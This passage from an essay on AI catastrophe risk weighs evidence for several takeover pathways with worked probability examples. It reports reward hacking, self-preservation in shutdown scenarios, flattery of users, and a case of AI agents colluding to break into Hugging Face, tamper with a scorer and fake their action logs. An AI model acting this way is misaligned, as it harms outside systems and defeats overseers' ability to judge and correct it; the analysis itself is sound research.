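After one clean period, the narrow estimate falls from 10% to about 2.7%, while the broad total falls from 20% to about 13.5%. A second clean period of the same kind, if independent of the first, would lower the narrow estimate to below 1% and the total to 11.7%. Further clean periods could not bring the total below about 11.1%, because an obedient AI that helps carry out a coup would also have a clean record.

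A person who lowers their estimate after a clean record must also raise it after a bad one. If somebody had caught the agents seeking power, the narrow estimate would have risen to about 31% and the broad total to about 38%, using the same figures.

None of this makes the broad claim false. It is more probable than the narrow one at every stage of the example, and Popper stressed that theories which rule out more are less probable. Testability is a reason to investigate a claim first, but treating it as a reason for belief can mislead. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* tells a parable in which a critic warns that an investment fund may collapse within two years or may last longer. The fund's spokesperson promises repayment with certainty and mocks the warning as unfalsifiable. The promise is easier to refute, but a sensible investor would still listen to the critic. Evidence can also count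 against the warning. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the fund is a fraud, and that a fraud has an even chance of surviving two years, should lower the probability of fraud from a half to a third if the fund repays its investors after two years.

A broad claim needs several tests because no single observation bears on all of its pathways. Suppose a second observation is 20% likely if one of the other pathways is going to cause a catastrophe and 80% likely otherwise. If researchers found both this and the first clean record, and the two were independent, the total probability of catastrophe would fall to about 5.9%. An advantage of arguing for each pathway separately is that someone has to look for the second observation.

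### A narrow argument that critics call unfalsifiable

The best-known complaint about untestable claims in this field concerns a narrow argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, and his colleague Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, they report, their critics expect to destroy the world.

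The book's central thesis is that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from people's, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. This argument is very narrow because it covers only one pathway, misaligned power-seeking.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with some support from the systems people can already study, but say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory about current training methods "functionally unfalsifiable" if it leads to no testable predictions about earlier systems. They find that the book relies on an analogy with evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have foreseen, and on stories about imaginary companies and aliens.

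Barnett and colleagues object most to the way Soares and Yudkowsky treat good behaviour. The book discounts a chatbot's friendliness because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly, and systems with many different goals could play that part. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take that idea seriously without some specific sign of a plot.

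The comparison is partly fair, but people have long experience of colleagues with cookies and none of superhuman AI. In terms of the worked example, Soares and Yudkowsky are disputing the 20%. A system that hides its aims until it is sure of winning would also produce a clean record, so the more likely someone thinks this behavior is, the less they can learn from a clean record.

| Chance of a clean record if misaligned power-seeking will cause a catastrophe | Narrow estimate afterwards | Broad total afterwards |
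|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| 70% | 8.9% | 19.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% |

In the last row, the clean record does not count for or against the claim, although the claim is as narrow as in the first row. A narrow argument is testable only if its defenders accept that some observation would be more likely if the argument were true than if it were false.

The dispute is about how suddenly AI systems become dangerous. Soares and Yudkowsky think developers have to solve the problem while AI is weak, and that the solution then has to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between. They point to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. AI systems at that level could resist people in some circumstances and not in others, so their developers would see problems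 and correct them. If that is right, some misaligned systems would try to take over too early and fail, and the first row of the table is closer to the truth than the last.

In their essay, Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also offer evidence against it. They say it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill people, which users rarely if ever find, and that the misbehaviour Soares and Yudkowsky cite, such as cheating on coding tasks, looks more human than alien. Both complaints can hold if the theory did imply something about early systems and its defenders withdrew the prediction when it failed. Barnett and colleagues suspect something like this, but leave open whether Soares and Yudkowsky reinterpreted their old claims or whether those claims were always too vague to be wrong.

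### Testing one theory against another

Defenders of the argument reply that we can test a theory only against a rival, where the two lead to different predictions. Suppose two engineers expect a river to rise all week, but one thinks the flood wall will break on Sunday and the other thinks it will hold. Rising water on Wednesday counts against the forecast of a third engineer who expected a dry week, but no measurement before Sunday can show which of the first two is right. If the first engineer's view is untestable until then, so is the second's.

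People who warned about AI early on did make predictions that set them apart from those who thought general AI was impossible in their lifetimes or who expected passive tools rather than agents. Progress has favoured the warnings over both views. It has done much less to distinguish the warnings from the view that companies will build very capable agents that turn out harmless. By this reasoning, Barnett and colleagues can't hold the lack of a decisive test against only one side.

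The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify great confidence. An astronomer who is certain that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 90% needs a detailed understanding of how AI systems come to have their goals, and that understanding would probably imply something about the systems of the next few years. Some outcomes are easier to predict than the steps towards them. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without being able to predict its moves, but the beginner knows this from a long record of lost games, and nobody has such a record for superhuman AI. Someone who puts the risk at 10% because the question is open is making a weaker claim, which needs less support.

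A successful prediction also counts for little if the rival theory predicted the same thing. A comment under a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay considers whether Yudkowsky deserves credit for foreseeing that modern systems would cheat to earn their rewards. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away from it, and it learned to ride in circles. Specialists already knew that badly designed rewards produce bad behaviour, so new examples don't favour the theory that advanced AI will kill everyone over the theory that engineers will keep fixing the rewards.

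Another comment there argues in defence that the behaviours that matter may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce a small demonstration, sceptics call it artificial. This is a reason to ask sceptics, too, to say in advance which demonstration would change their minds.

People who became more worried as language models improved can't also hold that nothing observable before a catastrophe bears on the risk. If fast progress raised their estimate, slow progress would have had to lower it.

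### Refining an argument or rescuing it

People may suspect defenders of a broad argument of adding a pathway whenever an old one looks weak. In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traced how the arguments for working on AI risk had changed. The early version, especially in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), focused on misaligned AI, assumed that some system's abilities would jump suddenly rather than grow gradually, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. Much of this argument depended on the jump. Without it, a single system could hardly get far enough ahead to take over the world, people could learn to align AI by trial and error, and weaker systems would try to hide their aims and fail.

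Later arguments dropped one or more of these features. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump but kept misalignment, arguing that the spread of unaligned systems through the economy would eventually cause human values to lose their influence, even if progress was gradual. They seemed undecided about whether to call this an existential risk. Other writers pointed to misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones, and that the harms from misuse, war and competition were seldom existential in scale.

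This history doesn't prove that anyone rescued a failed argument, because a group's arguments can change without any member changing their mind. A reply to Adamczewski's summary suggests how this could have happened. Some people already thought in 2010 that bad actors were the main danger from AI, and they may have joined the group since then. A hostile reader who thinks the group lost its main premise and went looking for others would need to compare what the same person claimed before and after the bad news.

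In the 1970s, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that changing a theory was respectable if the new version led to fresh predictions, some of which came true, and a bad sign if the change only explained away a failure. Dropping the jump does well by this standard. If progress is gradual, people should see misaligned systems fail in public for years beforehand, so the later argument is easier to test than the one it replaced. Another reader of Adamczewski's summary said developers might not correct those early failures because a flawed system may be well enough aligned to be useful. That is also a refinement, since it leads to the checkable prediction that companies will keep selling systems with faults they know about.

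Checking the total estimate is simpler. In the worked example, a clean record lowers the narrow estimate to 2.7% and the total to 13.5%. Suppose the person accepts 2.7% but still reports a total of 20%. They must have raised their estimate for the other pathways from 10% to about 17%, although the clean record justifies only 10.8%. Unless they have learned something new about coups or wars, that increase is a rescue.

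People sometimes discover a pathway they had overlooked, and they are right to add it. But a pathway that deserves 7% today probably deserved about as much last year, before they knew of it, so an honest revision also raises last year's total. The person should say "I ought to have said 27%, and now I say 20%", which shows both the mistake and the effect of the evidence.

### Writing the tests down in advance

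These comparisons are possible only if people record what they expected. Carlsmith gave probabilities for his premises partly because he wanted to make disagreement more productive. The same can be done for evidence. For each pathway, the person making the argument should write down:

1. an observation, worded so that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened;
2. the date by which it must happen;
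3. the chance that it will, and the estimate for the pathway in either case.

The third item has to satisfy an equation:

estimate now = P(it happens) × estimate if it happens + P(it doesn't) × estimate if it doesn't

If the two sides differ, the person already expects to change their mind in a particular direction and should do so now.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a version of this exercise in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records of prediction. The two groups looked for the questions whose answers would most change their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030. In the paper's example of a typical good question, a worried participant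 starts at 25% and thinks the event in question is 20% likely. If it happens, the estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These figures satisfy the equation, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25.

One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would move them. If years passed without one, the worried group would be somewhat reassured. The wording was still ambiguous. One reader asked whether avoiding shutdown meant renting space from several cloud companies, so that copies survived when one closed an account, or something much harder, such as breaking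 into secure computing centres.

In pairs of one worried participant and one sceptic, the median gap was 22.7 percentage points, and the researchers expected the answer to the METR question to narrow it only to about 21.5. Over the whole project, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

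Much of the disagreement was about events too far off to test in the 2020s. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on a wider question, the chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within a thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. Nobody will be able to check that wider claim for a very long time.

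The study's definition of existential catastrophe was fairly narrow, requiring extinction or a collapse that lasted a million years. A world in which people lived comfortably but had lost all influence would not have counted, so testing for gradual disempowerment requires a different question.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions with exact thresholds. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. For the eight forecasters who rated it, this question was far more informative than the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. It is a good test of a broad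 argument, but it can't distinguish between the pathways, since a dictator with obedient AI could do all of these things. To test one pathway, the question would have to specify who gave the order.

The table shows what a completed record might look like for the four pathways in the previous section's invented example. The tests and their probabilities are also invented.

| Pathway | Observation | Deadline | Chance of it | Estimate now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
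|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Outside any test, an AI system obtains money or computers against instructions and keeps running for a week after people try to stop it | 2030 | 20% | 5% | 13% | 3% |
| Worldwide coup with obedient AI | A head of government puts armed forces under AI systems that answer only to the leader's office | 2030 | 10% | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| War between obedient AI systems | Two armies exchange fire because an AI system gave a commander a false warning | 2035 | 20% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
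| Gradual disempowerment | A country that gets a fifth of its taxes from AI companies cuts spending on schools and health care by a quarter | 2040 | 10% | 4% | 13% | 3% |

A record like this also shows how strongly each claim depends on its test. For misaligned power-seeking, the chance of seeing the runaway system by 2030 if a catastrophe of this kind is coming is 20% × 13% ÷ 5%, or 52%. For the coup, the same calculation gives 28%. Plotters hide their preparations, so a quiet decade is weaker evidence against a coup and lowers the estimate by only one point. Anyone who finds that every test for a pathway gives a figure this low should admit that the estimate rests mostly on argument and will not move much for years.

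A theory about superhuman AI leads to predictions about the AI of 2030 only with further assumptions, for example that weak misaligned systems will be bad at hiding. If a prediction fails, the theory's defenders can blame the assumption, even when the test was written down in advance. Researchers who study consciousness face the same difficulty when rival camps design experiments together. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, written by researchers in one such project, explains that a theory which an experiment doesn't directly target may need auxiliary hypotheses to yield any prediction, and that its supporters may then have little confidence in the prediction. The sensible response is to write down the assumption beside the test and say how much a failure would count against the assumption rather than the theory.

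People may also change their minds less than they said they would. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tested their theories jointly with opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Many had refined their theories, but few had abandoned them. In the AI study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers may be reasonable if they have learned something new, but Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. If the members of a group wait for one another to change their minds, the group can keep its view whatever the evidence, so a test should name the event that would persuade the peers.

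A record of tests can't show whether the first estimate was any good because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, forecasts of very rare events are hard to check. Two people could start at 20% and 0.1%, pass every test in the same way, and still be far apart in 2040. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much their 2030 results should count towards trusting either group about 2100. Good forecasts for 2030 are a reason to take someone's view of 2035 seriously, but a weaker reason to accept their figure for 2100.

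## Judging three findings under each version

Most evidence about AI appears before anyone has written down what it would mean, and people with opposing views each explain why a new research review or company accident supports them. A reader can still weigh each finding against each pathway separately. Three findings from 2026 affect the case for each pathway very differently, although a writer could file all of them under "loss of control".

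### Nineteen studies of dangerous properties

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) was the first attempt to grade the evidence for loss of control systematically. It examined 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 for eight properties that writers on AI takeover consider necessary for a takeover. Some studies tested several properties, giving 25 study-property pairs.

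| Property | Meaning | Pairings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how developers score the system | 2 | Weakly plausible |
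| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to reach some end | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Working separately, three of the researchers rated each pairing on three kinds of validity, then settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property itself or only something that resembles it. Content validity is whether the test covers the property's important aspects, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They marked each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". One "insufficient" made a pairing speculative, and two "reasonable" marks made it highly plausible or highly implausible. Most of the rest were rated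 weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

"Weakly plausible" is therefore a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Uuk and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't mean the risk is unlikely. The label also partly reflects the scale, because a study with mostly cautionary marks automatically ends up in one of the "weakly" categories, and about 79% of all marks were "proceed with caution". All three raters agreed on 60% of the marks. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, though a measure designed for such lopsided ratings gave 0.67.

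The researchers had found evidence for the property in 20 of the 25 pairings, but much of it came from contrived settings. Denison and colleagues, for example, trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against it did not eliminate it. Lynch and colleagues put 16 leading models in crises where they faced being shut down, and some acted to preserve themselves. In these scenarios, a model could protect its goal only by doing something harmful, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

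Results like these should raise belief in misaligned power-seeking a little. Someone who thinks AI will seek power would have expected them, but so would someone who thinks language models readily act out the role a scenario suggests. If a person starts at 5% and thinks such results were 90% likely if the catastrophe is coming and 80% likely otherwise, the estimate rises to 5.6%. The evidence is also weaker because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, and striking positive results attract more attention than null results.

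#### The verdict against situational awareness

Situational awareness is the one property where the evidence, on balance, leans against models having it. An AI system that doesn't know it is being tested can't behave well for the test and badly afterwards, so the narrow argument depends on future systems having this property. Three of the six studies found evidence against it. The strongest, by Phuong and colleagues, was the only study in the review to earn two "reasonable" marks, and the models it tested failed most of what the researchers took to be tests of situational awareness. The other three studies found evidence for it, but a model that recognises a published test may only remember it from its training data.

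The verdict on situational awareness was also the least stable. When Uuk and colleagues repeated the exercise, they found the property highly implausible under stricter standards and weakly plausible under more generous ones. No other property switched between implausible and plausible.

How much should a verdict like this lower an estimate? Uuk and colleagues write that weak findings in current systems do not disconfirm the theoretical arguments for loss of control, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. They want policymakers to treat their results as a baseline for monitoring.

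This is mostly right for abilities. If a weak system can do something, a stronger one probably can too, but a weak system's failure is little evidence about its successors. Evidence that the models of mid-2025 lacked situational awareness should lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe in the next few years but hardly change the estimate for 2070. The defence is weaker for inclinations, because developers can train a tendency into a system or out of it, so greater capability does not make deception for the system's own ends inevitable. If early systems showed few such tendencies even when they had the chance to act on them, that would count against the theory, though the review can't settle this because it mostly covers abilities.

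The theory is "not disconfirmed" in the sense that nobody has refuted it, but a reader who raises an estimate because of the deception tests should still lower it a little because of the awareness tests.

#### The ceiling on realistic tests

Uuk and colleagues also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. A realistic test of whether an AI system would escape or seize power has to give it a real opportunity, which no responsible laboratory would allow. They describe this as a limit on the evidence people can gather, not as evidence that the capability is absent.

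The warning is sound, but it doesn't explain why nothing in the review reached "highly plausible". Under the rules Uuk and colleagues adopted, a study needs only two "reasonable" marks out of three, and none got one for external validity. Five of the pairings with positive findings had a "reasonable" mark for construct validity but missed a second because each covered only part of the property. Researchers could safely improve on that by testing more kinds of deception or reward hacking before they run into the ceiling.

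Even where the ceiling applies, people who believe in the danger have to name the artificial results or accidents that would lower their estimate.

#### The other pathways

The review offers little evidence about the other three pathways. It deliberately excludes passive loss of control, so no result could have affected the case for gradual disempowerment. None of the eight properties concerns how several AI systems interact. Uuk and colleagues note that persuasion and replication also matter for deliberate misuse, and a persuasive AI would certainly help someone planning a coup. But a system that deceives its own developers would be unreliable for that purpose. These effects are small and work in opposite directions.

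### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, less contrived evidence appeared by accident while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone on one task and solve it in a prescribed way. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved that way, which they hadn't intended. Many of the agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another.

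Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its internal systems.

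According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive in the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The agents could already produce a passing answer, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any answer they hadn't obtained in the prescribed way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could fool it or tamper with it. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the answers would have passed.

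The difference in motive matters for the narrow argument. An agent that steals answers is cheating, while one that tries to corrupt the scorer is interfering with how people judge its work. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some faked parts of the record of their own actions, although the investigators saw only small experiments of this kind, in about 7% of the records. However, Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the report, writes that the agents, whose target was the scorer, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

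#### How far it raises the narrow estimate

By Carlsmith's definition, this was small-scale misaligned power-seeking. The agents pursued a flawed objective by taking control of computers that nobody had given them, against their instructions. About 95% of the activity came from an internal research model. OpenAI didn't intend to release it and, as far as the investigators understood, hadn't built it to demonstrate bad behaviour. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on public sale, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

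The attack is also evidence against the verdict on situational awareness. Agents that work out how an evaluator will judge them and which records the evaluator is likely to check are using knowledge of their own circumstances, even if some of that knowledge was wrong. Anyone who lowered an estimate because the models of 2025 seemed to lack this ability should probably reverse the change.

Instrumental convergence is usually used to explain why an agent would protect itself, so it fits one feature of the attack less well. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own task would have had no reason to do this unless it thought it had already failed. Some of the agents did think that, but others seem to have had a general inclination to help their peers.

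How much the attack should change an estimate depends on what the sceptics expected. Suppose a person puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking at 5%, and thinks an incident like this was 50% likely by now if that catastrophe is coming. If they thought it 20% likely without a coming catastrophe, their estimate rises to about 12%. If they thought it 40% likely, because badly designed tests have always produced cheating, their estimate rises only to about 6%. Those who expect AI to improve gradually predicted public failures, so they would choose a figure nearer 40%. By the same reasoning, the attack counts slightly against the version of the theory in which a misaligned system hides its aims until it is sure of winning.

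For people who expect gradual change, the more troubling evidence is about how well developers correct problems. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal system. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage there, and OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some evaluations and replaced the system. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found new ways to communicate. OpenAI later deactivated the research model. The company did respond to the warnings, but it resumed experiments before it had solved the problem. That supports Carlsmith's expectation that developers would go ahead after warning incidents, though the evidence comes from one company and one month.

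Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. She said in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview that it might be the clearest warning anyone ever gets. The first claim is hard to assess because there is no agreed way to measure the distance to a takeover. The agents would still need, among other things, a lasting goal beyond passing a test and the ability to carry on when people intervene. Most of the important agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the others a day later. Knowing whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training gave them these tendencies, would help to judge the remaining distance, but both questions were outside the scope that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI.

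The report has other limits. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found errors in this work and could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say none of the unexplained redactions was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. These limits cast little doubt on the scale of the attack, which left over a thousand records, but they are a better reason for caution about motives.

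#### What it adds to the other pathways

The attack is very slight evidence for multi-agent failure. With 1,200 agents sharing discoveries and one handing out hundreds of assignments, the group reached results that a single agent probably could not have. But many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they made contact, and their collusion belongs under misaligned power-seeking. The report contains only a little evidence of harm that obedient systems could also cause by interacting. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and took their silence as agreement. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off a response that nobody wanted. Systems that share a goal can be careless in this way even when they obey their instructions.

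The attack has no bearing on gradual disempowerment. The investigation has some, because without AI the three investigators could not have read the evidence in the time they had, and they admit that they substantially deferred to its analysis. They resemble the ministers who can't check their budget advisers. But the investigators could have refused the help and taken longer, a choice the ministers had lost. It would be a stretch to change an estimate because of the investigation.

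A small group that could direct 700 such agents would have a formidable hacking force, which makes human seizure of power look more feasible. But the same agents broke their rules and took orders from other agents that had no authority over them, so the group might well find them pursuing something else. Until someone shows that developers can make these agents reliably obedient, it seems reasonable to leave the estimate for human seizure of power unchanged.

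### One and a half million conversations

Evidence about people losing influence without any hostile AI is scarcer. The largest piece is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, including Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw summaries of groups of them. On a test set, the main classifier's rating on a four-step scale was within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time.

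"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, the paper mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. For example, if an assistant confirms a user's belief in a government plot, the potential for distorting the user's view of reality is rated severe. The paper counts disempowerment as actual only when the conversation shows signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

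The rates were low:

- Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It was the commonest severe type.
- Signs that a distorted belief had taken hold appeared in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100.
- Signs of an action that went against the user's values appeared in 0.018%, or about one in 5,600.

The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. They think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

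At least moderate potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, or wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them.

The study counted conversations, so it can't show how many people were affected. If confirmed distortions of belief were spread evenly across all conversations, someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year would have a 38% chance of at least one. They almost certainly weren't, because the rates were higher among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or inclined to treat it as an authority. The true share of people affected could be much smaller.

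#### From a person to a civilisation

Sharma and colleagues distinguish their subject from gradual disempowerment, which they describe as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Either can happen without the other. Someone might let Claude write every message to a partner and keep the same vote, job and bargaining power. Conversely, a country's citizens might see the world accurately and act on their own values while its institutions no longer depended on them. The definition also excludes the loss of skills that a person doesn't need in order to see clearly or act on their values, such as navigating by the stars. Officials who forgot how to write a budget would therefore not automatically count, even though that loss of skill is the main problem in the budget case.

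The researchers suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If these teams' work no longer reflects the values people would have expressed without AI, the economy and culture could drift away from human values while humans are still involved in everything. This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure any part of it. Its data cover consumer conversations, and the risk was lowest in the technical subjects where most of the work was probably happening.

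A case for gradual disempowerment would also need signs that the distortions pushed society in a common direction or that people couldn't reverse them. The most frequent mechanism was flattery, in which Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed. If Claude confirms the separate suspicions of a million people, they may be badly off, but they haven't handed the future over to the values of an AI system. Their errors could still weaken a society by making it harder to agree on facts, which is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

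The most relevant result is that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer, of the kind developers use to train assistants, also sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition rewards whatever displaces people, and these results are a small example of a reward working in that direction. Conversations with potential for disempowerment also became more common over time, particularly after May 2025, but that trend comes from conversations users had chosen to rate. The kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

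Belief in gradual disempowerment should therefore rise slightly, mostly because of the approval ratings. The low rates barely support the idea, and someone who expected AI to be eroding most users' judgement by the end of 2025 should lower their estimate.

The study gives no reason to change the estimate for misaligned power-seeking. An assistant that flatters people is misaligned in a sense, since its developers would rather it didn't, but nothing in the conversations suggests that it was trying to gain power. Each conversation involved one person and one assistant, so the study provides no evidence about groups of AI systems. Plotters who had secretly made an assistant loyal to them could exploit users who treat it as an authority, but Sharma and colleagues didn't look for this, and the possibility was already known.

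### What each pathway can claim

| Pathway | Review by Uuk and colleagues | Attack on Hugging Face | Study by Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Raises slightly overall; the verdict on situational awareness lowers it, mainly for early dates | Raises, by an amount that depends on what sceptics expected | Unchanged |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unchanged, because the review leaves out passive loss of control | Unchanged | Raises slightly, because users approve of disempowering answers |
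| Multi-agent failure | Unchanged, because no property concerns interaction | Raises very slightly, through careless coordination; the collusion belongs in the first row | Unchanged |
| Human seizure of power | Unchanged | Unchanged; the agents were capable but disobedient | Unchanged |

All three findings support a broad argument, but only by as much as the changes in the table. The invented estimates from earlier total about 16% if the pathways are independent. If the three findings raise misaligned power-seeking from 5% to 7%, gradual disempowerment from 4% to 4.2% and a war between obedient AI systems from 3% to 3.1%, and leave a worldwide coup at 5%, the total becomes 18%.

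Someone making a broad argument may instead say that experts find loss of control plausible, that agents have already broken out of a test, and that ordinary users are surrendering their judgement, so the danger as a whole has grown. If they then raise the estimate for every pathway by the proportion justified for misaligned power-seeking, the total rises to almost 22%. Nearly four points of that are not supported by evidence for any pathway. The coup estimate has risen because agents disobeyed their instructions, and the estimate for gradual disempowerment has risen because of a review that excluded it. Counting the attack as both misaligned power-seeking and a multi-agent failure also inflates the total.

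The extra points could be legitimate if the findings revealed a cause that all the pathways share, such as companies deploying AI with too few checks. OpenAI's quick restart in July may be a sign of this. But Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and neither of the other two studies examined how companies control their systems.

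## Choosing research targets

A foundation with a year's grants to give, or a company hiring twenty safety researchers, has to decide which pathway to losing control to work on first. Such organizations often make this choice without considering it explicitly, based on how narrow or broad the argument that persuaded them was.

### What a narrow argument offers researchers

Misaligned power-seeking would result from how developers build an AI system, so researchers can divide the problem into parts and study each one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) do this for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pursues a long-term goal, knows that its developers don't want it to, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They trace this to three causes: specification gaming, where the rewards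 or training data encourage something the developers didn't want; goal misgeneralisation; and the ability to plan towards many different goals.

In one example, developers reward a system whenever they deploy its code. It could learn to write good code or merely to get its code accepted, and both goals earn the same rewards. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and check it less. It then plants a flaw that lets it release code without review.

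Shah and colleagues think planning is very likely to develop as systems improve, and that specification gaming is already common and hard to avoid. They are least sure about goal misgeneralisation. In April 2025 they knew of cases where a system had learned the wrong goal, but none where the goal was long-term. Researchers can therefore look for systems that have learned a wrong long-term goal.

The developer is also responsible for the problem and can retrain the model, watch it or keep it off the market. Shah and colleagues plan to train the model to have the right goals and, in case that fails, to limit the damage by treating the model like an employee who might be working against the company.

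Researchers could in principle recognise success. Misalignment would be ruled out if overseers had all the information available to the model when it gave an answer and never approved an answer wrongly. Shah and colleagues don't know whether anyone can achieve this with systems more capable than their overseers, but a laboratory can tell whether it is getting closer.

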